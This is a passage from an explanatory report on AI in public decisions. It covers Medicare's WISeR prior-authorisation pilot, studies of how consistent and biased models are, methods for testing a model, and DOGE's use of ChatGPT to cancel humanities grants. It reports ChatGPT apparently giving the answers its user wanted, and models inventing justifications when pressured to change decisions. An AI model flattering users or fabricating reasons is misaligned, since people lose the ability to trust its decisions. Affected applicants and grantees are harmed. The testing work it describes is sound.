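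The incentive grows with the price of the service, because a review costs about the same whatever that price is. For a service with a benchmark of $20,000, close to the average for a skin substitute in 2024, the company would still profit if 97 of the 100 doctors resubmitted. The quality multiplier makes little difference. Even the lowest band lowers the break-even point for the $1,000 service from about 67 doctors in 100 to 64.

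In *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, CMS defends the design by arguing that the company has a reason to get the first decision right, since it pays for every review, including any number of resubmissions. The cost of a review is the $60 in the example, which matters for a cheap service but hardly at all for an expensive one. CMS also audits decisions, and it can withhold payment or remove a company from the pilot. Losing the contract would cost a company far more than the 10% quality penalty, but the strength of this deterrent depends largely on whether companies believe CMS would remove them.

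Paying from savings gives a WISeR company more reason to look hard for bad requests than a contractor has if it recovers its costs whatever it decides. Medicare also doesn't pay for the company's technology if it finds no waste. But a contractor that recovers its costs regardless has no reason to refuse a good request, whereas CMS pays a WISeR company the same for a wrongful refusal that nobody contests as for a correct one.

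The benefits office would have the same problem if it paid a contractor this way. With a 25% share and no discount, each refusal of the $2,000 payment would earn the contractor $500. The model's 6,000 wrongful refusals would earn it up to $3 million, 60 times the model's annual running cost.

### Warnings about the incentive

Health Care Uncovered, whose writers oppose the pilot, reports that Medicare's own actuary warned of the companies' "incentive to deny as many claims as possible" and of possible effects on patients. It cites records that CMS released under a lawsuit.

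Medicare also had a similar arrangement with its recovery audit contractors, which look for claims it should not have paid and earn a share of what they save. *CMS Is Getting WISeR About Medicare Waste* (2025), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that doctors and hospitals have long complained that these contractors deny claims too aggressively. Doctors and hospitals have an interest in complaining because they lose money when a claim is denied, but their complaints gave CMS a reason to expect similar problems with WISeR.

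The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded in a legal decision on 12 May 2026 that CMS should have sent Congress the notice launching WISeR before it took effect. According to the decision, reprinted in Congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), the regional contractors still formally approve or deny each claim but must follow the company's answer. The GAO found that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies. CMS's parent department had argued that the notice was only guidance. The GAO did not consider whether the companies' refusals were right.

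### The first months

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the pilot. The records released so far include letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes the letters and the replies.

| Company | CMS's complaint | Company's reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genzeon | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days | It took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
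| Zyter | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | It had joined about a month late, and said the problems were technical and did not affect clinical review |
| Virtix Health | Some decision letters were blank or incomplete, and its pattern of denials raised questions | No written reply in the release |
| Innovaccer | Its online portal was still not working after CMS had extended the deadline by a month | No written reply in the release |

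CMS told Innovaccer that it would withhold payments if the company missed further deadlines. Zyter said that by 28 February it was meeting the pilot's deadlines.

Other records describe longer delays. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, found a request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. One doctor's office in Ohio reported waiting more than six weeks just for the tracking number that Medicare assigns to a request.

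The evidence on denial rates is weaker. A status report from 30 March gives decisions for two companies, one of which, Virtix, had denied more requests than it approved. EFF says the two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in three months, but Financial Express, citing EFF, gives the total as 5,944.

A denial rate above 50% is far higher than in Medicare Advantage, where insurers approve about 92% of requests in full. Part of the difference may arise because CMS chose services for WISeR where it suspected waste, and because a company can refuse a request for a technical error or missing paperwork. Doctors new to the process probably made many such errors in the first three months. The number of Virtix's refusals that became approvals on resubmission would be more informative than the denial rate.

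In an April survey by the Washington State Hospital Association, 16 hospitals reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks, and that they had hired staff to handle the paperwork. The sample is small, and hospitals lose income when procedures are late, but the delays they describe are consistent with CMS's own letters.

Michael Edgerly, a Vietnam veteran in Washington, could not walk because of back pain when his doctor prescribed a steroid injection. Virtix refused it three weeks later, and approval took another four weeks, Health Care Uncovered reported. If the approval came through a resubmission, Virtix earned nothing from the case. The payment rule protects Medicare's money when a company reverses a refusal, but it did not prevent Edgerly's seven-week wait.

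### What happened to the number of treatments

Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University measured the pilot's effect in a research letter that the medical journal *JAMA* published on 26 October. HealthDay (2026) reported that they used records covering more than 310 million patients.

Neprash and Barnett used a method called difference-in-differences. They measured the change in the six WISeR states between 2024–2025 and the first half of 2026, then subtracted the change in the rest of the country over the same period. For example, if injections had fallen by 20% in the WISeR states and 5% elsewhere, they would attribute a fall of about 15 percentage points to the pilot. This assumes that both groups of states would have followed the same trend without the pilot.

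The WISeR pilot reduced spinal steroid injections by an estimated 15.0% and the other listed services by an estimated 19.5%. Use of services that did not need authorisation did not change significantly, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. This makes it less likely that something else, such as a general fall in doctor visits, explains the reductions.

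But a count of treatments can't show whether the patients needed them. Neprash said the researchers can't yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". Finding out would require medical records for the patients who went without treatment, and some measure of their pain, mobility or later treatment. Some of the missing injections may also have been only delayed, since the study period includes the months with the worst backlogs.

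We also can't tell from the study whether AI or the payment rule caused the fall, because CMS introduced both on the same day and in the same states as prior authorisation. Prior authorisation alone might have caused it. Spending on the five outpatient services fell by about 31% over four years when the regional contractors, whom CMS reimburses for their costs, handled the requests.

### Haste, payment or AI

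The strongest evidence in the records is of a rushed launch. CMS launched the pilot six months after announcing it. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was incomplete and that it had not had time to test it fully with doctors. It said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Innovaccer earns nothing from an approval, so the payment rule can't explain this plan. Late letters and a missing portal also look like results of the rushed start, and a company can fix them.

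Some of the burden comes from prior authorisation itself and would remain even if every company worked perfectly. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026) describes Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma who used to drive two and a half hours to Oklahoma City each quarter for a spinal injection. In February he made the trip and learned on arrival that he now needed approval. He had to return about a month later to get the injection.

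It is harder to show that the payment rule has caused wrongful refusals. The formula creates an incentive to refuse requests, and Virtix's high denial rate is what you would expect if the company responded to it, but missing paperwork or strict clinicians could produce the same rate. CMS could test this by sending a random sample of refused requests, mixed with approved ones, to clinicians at the regional contractors without telling them the company's decisions. If those clinicians approved many of the refused requests, that would suggest the company was too strict. If they disagreed with a larger share of refusals for expensive services than for cheap ones, that would suggest that the payment rule was influencing decisions, although expensive services may also be harder to judge.

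AI is the part of WISeR that the records cover least. EFF asked for any tests of the companies' software for accuracy and bias, and it says important questions about these systems remain unanswered. A clinician must confirm every refusal, but clinicians may just accept what the software recommends. To find out how often this happens, CMS would need to compare the software's recommendation with the clinician's decision on each request, then check both against the coverage rules. Without that comparison, nobody can say how many of WISeR's refusals began as an AI error, or whether the AI has worked well.

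CMS has hired the research firm Mathematica to evaluate whether the pilot reduces spending without reducing the quality of care, according to a contract listed by HigherGov. CMS still plans to expand the pilot, and a planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions. Waiting several weeks for one of these could do much more harm than waiting that long for a knee operation.

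### The dispute over funding

In July 2026 the Senate voted 46–50 along party lines against taking up a resolution to cancel the pilot, as Olsen reported in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (2026). Some Republicans also oppose the pilot. In June the Republican-controlled House Appropriations Committee had approved a spending bill that would bar federal money from WISeR or any similar programme in traditional Medicare.

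That bill stalled, and Congress passed a stopgap law that left the pilot running. The stopgap expires on 11 December 2026, so opponents could try to put the ban into whatever replaces it. The Senate Appropriations Committee released seven of its own funding bills in November, according to Holland & Knight (2026), and the two chambers must agree on a final text. If they only extend the current funding, the decision on the ban will pass to the new Congress, where Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January.

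A committee vote does not reliably predict what Congress will enact. The same House committee approved a ban on funding WISeR in September 2025, before the pilot started, but Congress left the ban out of the spending law the president signed the following February, according to *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, a KFF analysis republished by InsuranceNewsNet.

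## Testing whether a model decides like cases alike

The WISeR records released so far don't show whether the companies' software would give the same answer to the same request twice. An organisation considering a model can test this itself. The imaginary benefits office pays $0.50 each time the model decides a case, so running 1,000 old applications ten times each would cost $5,000, while using the model would save the office more than $2 million a year.

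The office would collect past cases and decide the right answer for each. It would then run each case through the model several times unchanged, run it again with changes that shouldn't affect the answer, and score the results.

### Collecting the cases

The tester should draw most of the cases at random from recent files. The tester removes the original decision from each file and asks two or three experienced officials to decide the case separately under the written rule. The original decision makes a poor answer key because, as in CVS's test, it may be wrong. If the officials all agree, the case can count as obvious. If they split, the case is still useful for measuring consistency, but the tester shouldn't score the model's accuracy on it as though the answer were certain.

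A random sample can miss a small group, such as applicants paid in cash, so the office should add more of their files and score them separately.

Including some invented cases also helps, because the tester knows exactly how they differ. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to write a résumé with every required qualification for each of 14 jobs. They then removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three desirable ones, which gave them 210 résumés. When 15 experts checked the job criteria and the résumés, their agreement averaged 81%, so even a carefully built test contains some debatable answers.

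### Running the same file again

Most systems have a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At zero, the system should always pick the most probable token and so give the same answer every time, but in practice it may not. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini the same consumer complaints on different days at a temperature of zero, and the model's choice of remedy changed for 2.8% of them.

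Some models are more consistent than others. Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) asked five models about 60 short dilemmas, three times each and also at a temperature of zero, in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer one dilemma and gave the same answer every time on the other 59. GPT-5 was consistent on 95% of the 60, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 90% and DeepSeek-R1 on 85%.

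Meta's much smaller Llama-3-8B was stable on all 60, but it endorsed the proposed action only 17% of the time, compared with 39–44% for the other four. Because it usually rejected the action, its answers had little room to vary. The dilemmas had no agreed answers, so the results don't show which model was right.

Models can change their answers much more often when a case is borderline. In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) described four hospital patients whose treatment is also disputed among doctors. They put each case to six models, five times per model, using the ordinary web versions available in spring 2025. One patient had heart failure and a haemoglobin level of 6.9, just under a common threshold of 7 for a blood transfusion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recommended waiting in three runs and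 transfusing in two, while Grok 3 recommended waiting in two and transfusing in three.

GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash also changed their recommendation for at least one patient. Only OpenEvidence, a model specialised in medical literature, gave the same recommendation in all five runs for every patient. But Landon and colleagues note that it was the only model whose answers left out the risk of stroke when the question was whether a patient should restart a blood thinner. Four patients are too few to rank the models, but a doctor who asks only once can't tell whether asking again might produce the opposite recommendation.

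### Changing what should not matter

The unchanged runs provide a baseline for the altered files. If 3% of decisions flip when nothing changes, a 3% flip rate after rewording is no evidence that the rewording had any effect.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) made this comparison by asking GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B who was at fault in 2,939 personal disputes from Reddit. The models gave inconsistent verdicts on 8.3% of disputes even when nothing was edited. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which is no more than this baseline. Retelling the dispute from a different point of view flipped 24.3%, well above the baseline.

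However, the 8.3% probably overstates the background noise, because a dispute counted towards it if any of three runs differed, while each edited version had only one chance to differ from the usual verdict. A tester should compare equal numbers of runs, or a small effect of rewording could go unnoticed.

The wording and position of the instructions can matter as much as the file. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers usually put standing instructions. On a sample of 100 unedited disputes, this flipped 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Asking for the explanation before the verdict flipped 21% and 13%, respectively. Among four models that reason at length before answering, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, changes of this kind and edits to the disputes flipped 19.4% of verdicts overall.

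Decisions about benefits may be steadier than verdicts on the Reddit disputes, because a written rule governs them. Even in those disputes, verdicts that only the other person was at fault flipped less often (8.9%) than verdicts that nobody was at fault (54.0%).

The order of the options also matters. Roy and colleagues asked four models, MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B, to choose the stronger of two résumés. All four chose the stronger one significantly more often when it came second. When it came first, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it less than half the time. An employer that compares candidates in pairs should therefore run each pair in both orders. If the answer changes, the employer should treat the pair as a tie or send it to a person.

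Next the tester changes personal details that are irrelevant under the rule. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, did this with 1,100 Chinese court judgments. They varied 65 kinds of detail, including the defendant's sex, the judge's age and whether the court broadcast the trial online, and asked 16 models to pass sentence. They left out cases where the law makes a detail relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case. The 15 models they ran at temperature zero gave a different output in more than 15% of cases, on average, when a detail changed.

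That figure counts any difference in the output, and some of the differences might have appeared without an edit. But every model shifted its sentences in a consistent direction for many of the details, and 14 of the 15 showed significant bias overall. When the defendant's sex had a significant effect, for example, the models generally gave women lighter sentences. Hu and colleagues found fewer significant biases in the less consistent models, perhaps because the noise hid them. An unstable model can therefore look fairer than it is, and the office would need more cases to detect a bias in it.

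Writing style is another detail that is irrelevant under most rules. Priest took 1,000 complaints about US financial companies and had two models rewrite each one in 36 styles, to suggest writers of different ages, places, education and social status. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money. Jev is a model that gives a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text.

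Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 3.8% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, 6.3% with GPT-5-mini and 2.6–3.3% with Jev. These rates look low partly because the models awarded money in only about one case in ten. If GPT-4o-mini had awarded money at random at its usual rate of 8.6%, two versions would have differed about 16% of the time.

Rewriting can also change the facts by accident. Priest had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2 compare a sample of the rewrites with the originals. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged a change that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of the rewrites, and GPT-5.2 did so in 11.7%. Leaving out the flagged rewrites barely reduced GPT-4o-mini's flips, so altered facts probably don't explain most of the flips. But the two models mostly flagged different rewrites, so a person should read at least a sample.

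Finally, the tester needs to include changes that should alter the decision, because a model that refused everyone would have a flip rate of zero. In Priest's test, the models responded 49 to 387 times more strongly to changes in the relevant facts than to writing style, so their fairly low flip rates didn't come from ignoring the complaint.

### Why a steady average can mislead

Suppose the model approves each of 10,000 eligible applicants to the benefits office in eight runs out of ten, and decides every other case the same way on every run. A single run then refuses about 2,000 of them. The model also refuses another 4,000 eligible people on every run, so wrongful refusals total about 6,000, the number in the office's figures.

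A second run also refuses about 2,000 of the 10,000, so accuracy stays at 92%, but the first run refused only about 400 of these people. The second run approves about 1,600 people whom the first run refused, and refuses about 1,600 whom the first run approved. The two runs therefore disagree on 3,200 of the 100,000 cases, a flip rate of 3.2%.

That figure hides 10% of all applicants whose outcome depends on chance. Each of these 10,000 people has only a 32% chance of getting different decisions in two runs (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), so most of them look stable, though more runs would identify more of them.

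| Runs per case | Cases with at least one different decision | Cases right on every run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | unknown | 92.0% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 90.4% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 87.3% |
| 10 | 8.9% | 85.1% |
| 20 | 9.9% | 84.1% |

A report of a flip rate should therefore give the number of runs. The same thing happened with the consumer complaints. Any two versions of a complaint rarely led to different decisions, but 10–23% of complaints led to money in some of the 36 styles and not in others. Older, better-educated and higher-status styles did slightly better on average, but no gap between groups in the rate of monetary awards was larger than half a percentage point. An audit that compared only those groups would have missed most of the instability.

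*Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in models asked the same exam questions ten times. A model counted as consistent on a question if at least nine of its ten answers matched. At a low temperature, the small model Llama-3-8B-instruct averaged 64.5% accuracy, and its score varied by about 0.2 percentage points between runs, but it was consistent on only 79% of the questions. Three models roughly six to nine times as large were consistent on 96–99%, so an office that picks a small model to save money has more reason to test it this way.

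Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models had to decide whether a contract supported a statement, contradicted it or didn't mention it. Some requests asked about one statement, and others listed 17 and asked for one answer or all of them. GPT-5.6 Terra got 75 of 90 answers right whether it was asked to answer for one statement or all 17, but seven of its answers changed. Three went from wrong to right, three from right to wrong, and one from one wrong answer to another.

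### What voting can and cannot fix

The office could run each case five times and use the majority decision. The model would then refuse one of the 10,000 unstable applicants only if at least three of the five runs did so. The probability of that is:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.0579

The five-run vote would refuse about 579 of them instead of 2,000, so wrongful refusals would fall from 6,000 to about 4,579. The four extra runs per case would cost $200,000 a year, or about $141 for each wrongful refusal avoided. That is cheaper than paying an official $2.50 to glance at each case, which costs $250,000 and corrects 1,200 refusals. But voting doesn't help the other 4,000 people, because all five runs refuse them.

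The office could also use the five runs to find the cases where the model's decision varies. There would be about 6,720 of these, and having officials decide them all at $25 each would cost $168,000.

Voting works this well only because I assumed the model is usually right about the unstable applicants. If it approved an eligible person only four times in ten, a majority vote of five runs would approve them about 32% of the time, which is worse than a single run.

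Majority voting may help less with real models. Zhang and colleagues tried majority votes of three with Jev, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Voting changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.1 percentage points on an initial set of 30 contract questions, and by between −1.0 and +0.4 points on another 93. All these changes were small enough to be due to chance. An office should therefore check that voting helps on its own cases before paying for the extra runs.

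### Models that are consistently wrong

Voting can fail mainly because a model may give the same wrong answer every time. Zhang and colleagues measured this in a September 2026 study of ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They asked each of the 30 questions 12 times, three times in each of four formats.

| Model | Average accuracy | Right all 12 times | Same wrong answer all 12 times | Answers varied or were invalid |
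| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.7% | 24 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.3% | 22 | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.9% | 19 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 80.6% | 20 | 2 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.4% | 22 | 6 | 2 |

GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer every time to 28 of the 30 questions, making it one of the two most consistent models, but six of those 28 answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 varied more but still got more questions right on every run. With only 30 questions, a difference of two or three may be due to chance, so this isn't good evidence that Sonnet 5 is the better model for contracts. On 2,091 other judgements, each requested once, their accuracy was almost the same (82.4% for Sonnet 5 and 81.8% for Astra), although Astra cost about eight times as much per contract.

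The test of 93 more questions, with four of the models, also showed that a model can give the same wrong answer on every run. When all 12 answers matched, Claude Sonnet 5 was right 92% of the time and Jev 80%. An organisation that accepted unanimous answers and sent only split ones to a person would miss the unanimous answers that were wrong.

Consistent errors are easier to investigate because the same file will reproduce them. Most of Jev's consistent errors involved statements that the contract didn't mention, which the model treated as supported or contradicted. A benefits office that found a similar pattern could send every case of that kind to officials while it looked for the cause.

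### Checking the reasons as well as the decision

A yes-or-no decision can stay the same even when the model's assessment changes. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, MiniMax-M3's average score for it fell from 72.0 to 59.5. But the model still recommended shortlisting the candidate on every run, so its flip rate was zero even though the candidate didn't meet the requirements.

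The same score can also mean different things in different models. The cut-off that best separated the candidates MiniMax-M3 rejected from those it shortlisted was 53 out of 100, compared with 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An employer that switched models but kept its old cut-off could change who gets an interview without changing its written policy.

The tester should save the model's stated reasons and check them against the file. Roy and colleagues did this after sending models improper requests to change a decision. In all 93 cases where the decision changed as requested, the justification had a new problem. For example, a model might mark a missing qualification as met, although the résumé hadn't changed. New problems also appeared in 8 of the 2,098 cases where the decision stayed the same.

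These were deliberate attempts to influence the model, so the figures don't show how often its reasons are wrong in ordinary use. But they are a good reason not to treat a tidy explanation as evidence that the model followed the rule. A reviewer who reads only that explanation could approve a decision that the file doesn't support.

### How far the results apply to newer models

The most recent OpenAI and Anthropic models that these studies tested as decision-makers are GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5 and the GPT-5.6 models. Priest's study came out in November 2026, but the OpenAI models it tested, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, are older and cheaper. It used Claude Opus 5.5 only to check the rewrites. The hospital study is older still, and its results may be a poor guide to current models.

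The medical studies don't establish that newer models are more stable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its advice in two of five runs on one patient, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't change any answers, but the second study used different questions and a lower temperature. Hu and colleagues found that newer models were not significantly less biased, although they mostly tested small and medium-sized models without extended reasoning.

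An office that processes 100,000 applications has an incentive to use a cheaper model. It should test the exact model it plans to use, because a good result for a supplier's best model is not evidence about the smaller one the supplier installs. It should test again if the supplier replaces the model.

### When to stop a deployment

None of these studies sets a pass mark. Roy and colleagues leave acceptable levels of risk to further research, and Priest says that whether a gap matters depends on the decision and its consequences. An office can still set a limit based on the harm a wrong decision would do.

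If the rule gives one right answer and the model can only approve or refuse, then whenever two runs disagree, one of them is wrong. The average error rate must be at least half the flip rate between two runs. For the benefits office, a flip rate of 3.2% means at least 1,600 wrong decisions a year. The actual number of errors from chance is 2,000, because both runs are wrong by chance for about 400 people, and these cases don't add to the flip rate.

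The model saves the office $24.50 per decision. If a wrong decision does $2,450 of harm, that saving can justify at most one extra error in 100 decisions. If the model's systematic errors alone are as common as the officials' mistakes, every error it makes by chance is extra. Its flip rate would then have to be 2% or lower, and the office's model is above that limit.

The number of test cases needed depends on this limit. If none of *n* random cases flips, the true flip rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no flips on 59 dilemmas, but its true flip rate on similar dilemmas could still be as high as about 5%.

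| Harm from one wrong decision | Extra errors the saving can justify | Highest acceptable flip rate | Cases needed if none flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2,450 | 1 in 100 | 2% | 150 |
| $24,500 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| $245,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.02% | 15,000 |

If the harm is ten times as great, the test needs ten times as many cases. Even one flip raises the number needed by more than half, so an office that expects a few should start with a larger sample. It should apply the same limit to each group that the model might treat differently. For the first row of the table, that means at least 150 applicants who are paid in cash, not 150 applicants in total.

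Obvious cases, meaning those on which informed people agree, need a stricter standard. A flip on a borderline case may reflect doubt about how the rule applies, but such doubt cannot explain a flip on an obvious one. If the model changes its decision on even one obvious case, the office should stop the deployment until it finds out why. It should also stop if the model gets an obvious case wrong on every run, even though the flip rate would then be zero.

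These limits let a saving for the office offset harm to an applicant. Many people would reject that trade for decisions about someone's liberty or only source of income, and would want a lower limit. A higher limit may be reasonable if the model only suggests the order in which officials read files and they get to every file, since a flip then causes a delay at worst.

For the most serious decisions, an agency may have too few past cases to show that a model is stable enough. An agency that makes 2,000 such decisions a year would need more than seven years of files to reach 15,000 cases. It shouldn't let the model make those decisions until it has that evidence.

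## Finding out why a model fails an obvious case

An office that stops using a model because it failed an obvious case needs to find the cause before deciding whether to resume. The fault may be in the instruction, in the evidence the software sent with it, or in the model itself. Each needs a different repair. For example, a better model won't help if the software never sends it the applicant's key document.

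The model always refuses Ela, the invented applicant who is paid in cash. The instruction may ask for "proof of regular wages" without explaining that an employer's letter counts. The software may send the model only the first few pages of her file, leaving out the letter on page nine. Or the model may refuse her even when it has a clear rule and the letter.

An easy first check is to print exactly what the model received and give it to a new member of staff, because an experienced official would fill in the gaps from memory. If the newcomer can't reach the right decision from those pages, the problem is in the instruction or the evidence. If they reach it straight away, the problem is more likely to be the model.

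The office can then change one thing at a time. Suppose it takes 100 of the 4,000 eligible applicants whom its model refuses on every run, and reruns the model on each case five times after each repair. That's 1,000 runs, which cost $500.

| Set-up (invented results) | Still refused on every run |
| --- | --- |
| Original instruction, shortened file | 100 |
| Clearer instruction, shortened file | 55 |
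| Clearer instruction, whole file | 20 |

If the model now approves the other 80 applicants every time, and the sample is typical, the two repairs would cut these 4,000 wrongful refusals to about 800. Adding the 2,000 that come from chance would bring the total to 2,800, slightly fewer than the officials' 3,000. The office should also rerun files that the model used to decide correctly, since an instruction that accepts more kinds of proof may lead it to approve people who don't qualify. The office shouldn't draw firm conclusions from the split between the two repairs, because some applicants may have needed both.

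### The humanities grants

The best-documented failure of an instruction happened at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US agency that funds museums, archives and scholarship. In early 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. In March, two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new body set up to cut spending, came to the NEH to choose which grants to cancel. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before.

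One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT 1,162 short grant descriptions. The American Historical Association, which sued over the cancellations, has published his prompt. He began with "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and asked for a "Yes" or "No" followed by a brief explanation, all in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term, according to the judge in the case, Colleen McMahon (2026), in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

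Several features of this prompt make a "yes" more likely. "At all" invites the model to find the slightest connection, and nothing in the prompt allows it to answer that a description is unclear. The order matters too. A model produces its answer one token at a time, so once it has written "Yes", the explanation can only justify that answer. (Some models reason before they answer, which would reduce this problem.)

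ChatGPT answered "yes" for a project to digitise old radio broadcasts of the Boston Pops orchestra, on the grounds that sharing cultural heritage promotes inclusion. It also answered "yes" for a scholarly edition of ancient Roman laws, a museum of ornamental metalwork, and a grant for a heating and ventilation system. For a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, it summarised the project and added "#DEI" without giving any connection.

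A definition of DEI would probably have cleared the Roman laws. It might not have helped with the history of plastics, where the explanation has nothing to do with DEI and the model may have been at fault. It would have made no difference to a documentary about the Colfax massacre, in which a white mob killed Black Americans after the Civil War. Fox testified that he agreed with ChatGPT about that grant because the film focused on a single race. ChatGPT had given him the answer he wanted, so this wasn't a technical failure that a better prompt could fix.

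McMahon found that DOGE cancelled 1,057 grants because it had identified them as related to DEI. That count differs from the number of times ChatGPT answered "yes", because NEH staff had already rated many grants for their connection to DEI. According to the American Council of Learned Societies, another plaintiff, Fox simply marked every grant the staff had flagged as involving DEI. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 of the grants awarded under President Biden. Because DOGE spared so few, it might have cancelled most of the others even without ChatGPT.

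Fox and his colleague, Nate Cavanaugh, read the descriptions in the spreadsheet but none of the grant applications. McMahon saw no evidence that they had meaningfully checked ChatGPT's explanations, and the government couldn't name one grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with an explanation. On 1 April the NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, asked DOGE to spare any grant whose stated rationale made clear that it had no DEI component. Fox and Cavanaugh refused, and DOGE sent the cancellation letters under McDonald's name. He later testified that he hadn't known the rationales came from ChatGPT.

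### What the judge decided

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled the cancellations unlawful on three grounds. They violated the First Amendment, because the government had withdrawn money from private speakers over their perceived views and their association with the previous administration. They violated the equal protection guarantee of the Fifth Amendment, because DOGE had selected grants by race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics. DOGE also had no legal authority to cancel NEH grants.

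None of these grounds depends on ChatGPT having made mistakes. McMahon called many of the classifications incoherent, but wrote that DOGE's deliberate attempt to eliminate grants for disfavoured ideas was what mattered.

The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon answered that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument", since DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. ChatGPT's output also became evidence on equal protection. In hundreds of cases, its explanation showed that it had classified a grant as DEI solely because the project concerned a particular race, sex or other protected trait.

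McMahon also suggested that ChatGPT may have inferred that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to satisfy him. This is plausible, since language models often give the answer a user seems to want, but she was speculating. Someone could test this by giving the model the same descriptions with a neutral question, or by asking it for reasons to keep each grant.

Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* reported that the judge permanently blocked the government from enforcing the cancellations. The law firm Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026) adds that she barred the government from spending the money elsewhere, and calls the ruling an important precedent on AI. But one trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts, and this one may be overturned. The federal appeals court for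 New York is considering the case, according to Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

### Repairing an instruction

A faulty instruction usually produces mistakes that are biased in one direction and recur when someone reruns the case. The model's explanations often repeat the vague wording that caused the mistakes, as ChatGPT's did with "inclusive" and "inclusivity".

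To repair it, the office should define each term that decides a case and give examples that meet the definition and examples that don't. It should let the model answer "unclear" and should send those cases to a person. It should also ask the model for the relevant passage from the file before the decision, so that a reviewer can check the evidence.

Then it needs to test the instruction on cases where people agree the answer is no. If Fox had started with 50 grants that the NEH's staff considered unrelated to DEI, he could have seen within minutes how many of them ChatGPT would flag.

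A tester who corrects only one kind of mistake can make the other kind worse. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the instructions for an AI tool that DOGE used to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), for example, and found that the only clarifications prompted by earlier errors dealt with contracts the tool had failed to flag. Sahil Lavingia, the engineer who wrote the tool, said one addition probably came after a colleague complained that the tool wasn't "being aggressive enough". A benefits office would be doing the same if it rewrote the instruction after every wrongful approval but never after a wrongful refusal.

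### The Veterans Affairs contracts

The VA runs hospitals for US veterans and pays them benefits. In February 2025 the president gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government, started on 17 March and had a first version of his tool working the next day. The tool looked for contracts the VA could cancel, which he labelled "munchable".

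The tool used a model first to extract basic facts from each contract, such as its number and total value, and then to classify the contract as munchable or not. At both steps, the software sent the model only the first 10,000 characters of the contract, or about 2,500 words, even though OpenAI offered models that could take more than 50 times as much. Lavingia told ProPublica that he had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract.

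One contract covered the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients, and described the lifts as critical safety devices that needed regular inspection. The model recorded "not found" for every fact it was supposed to extract, assumed the contract was for administrative or support services, and marked it as munchable.

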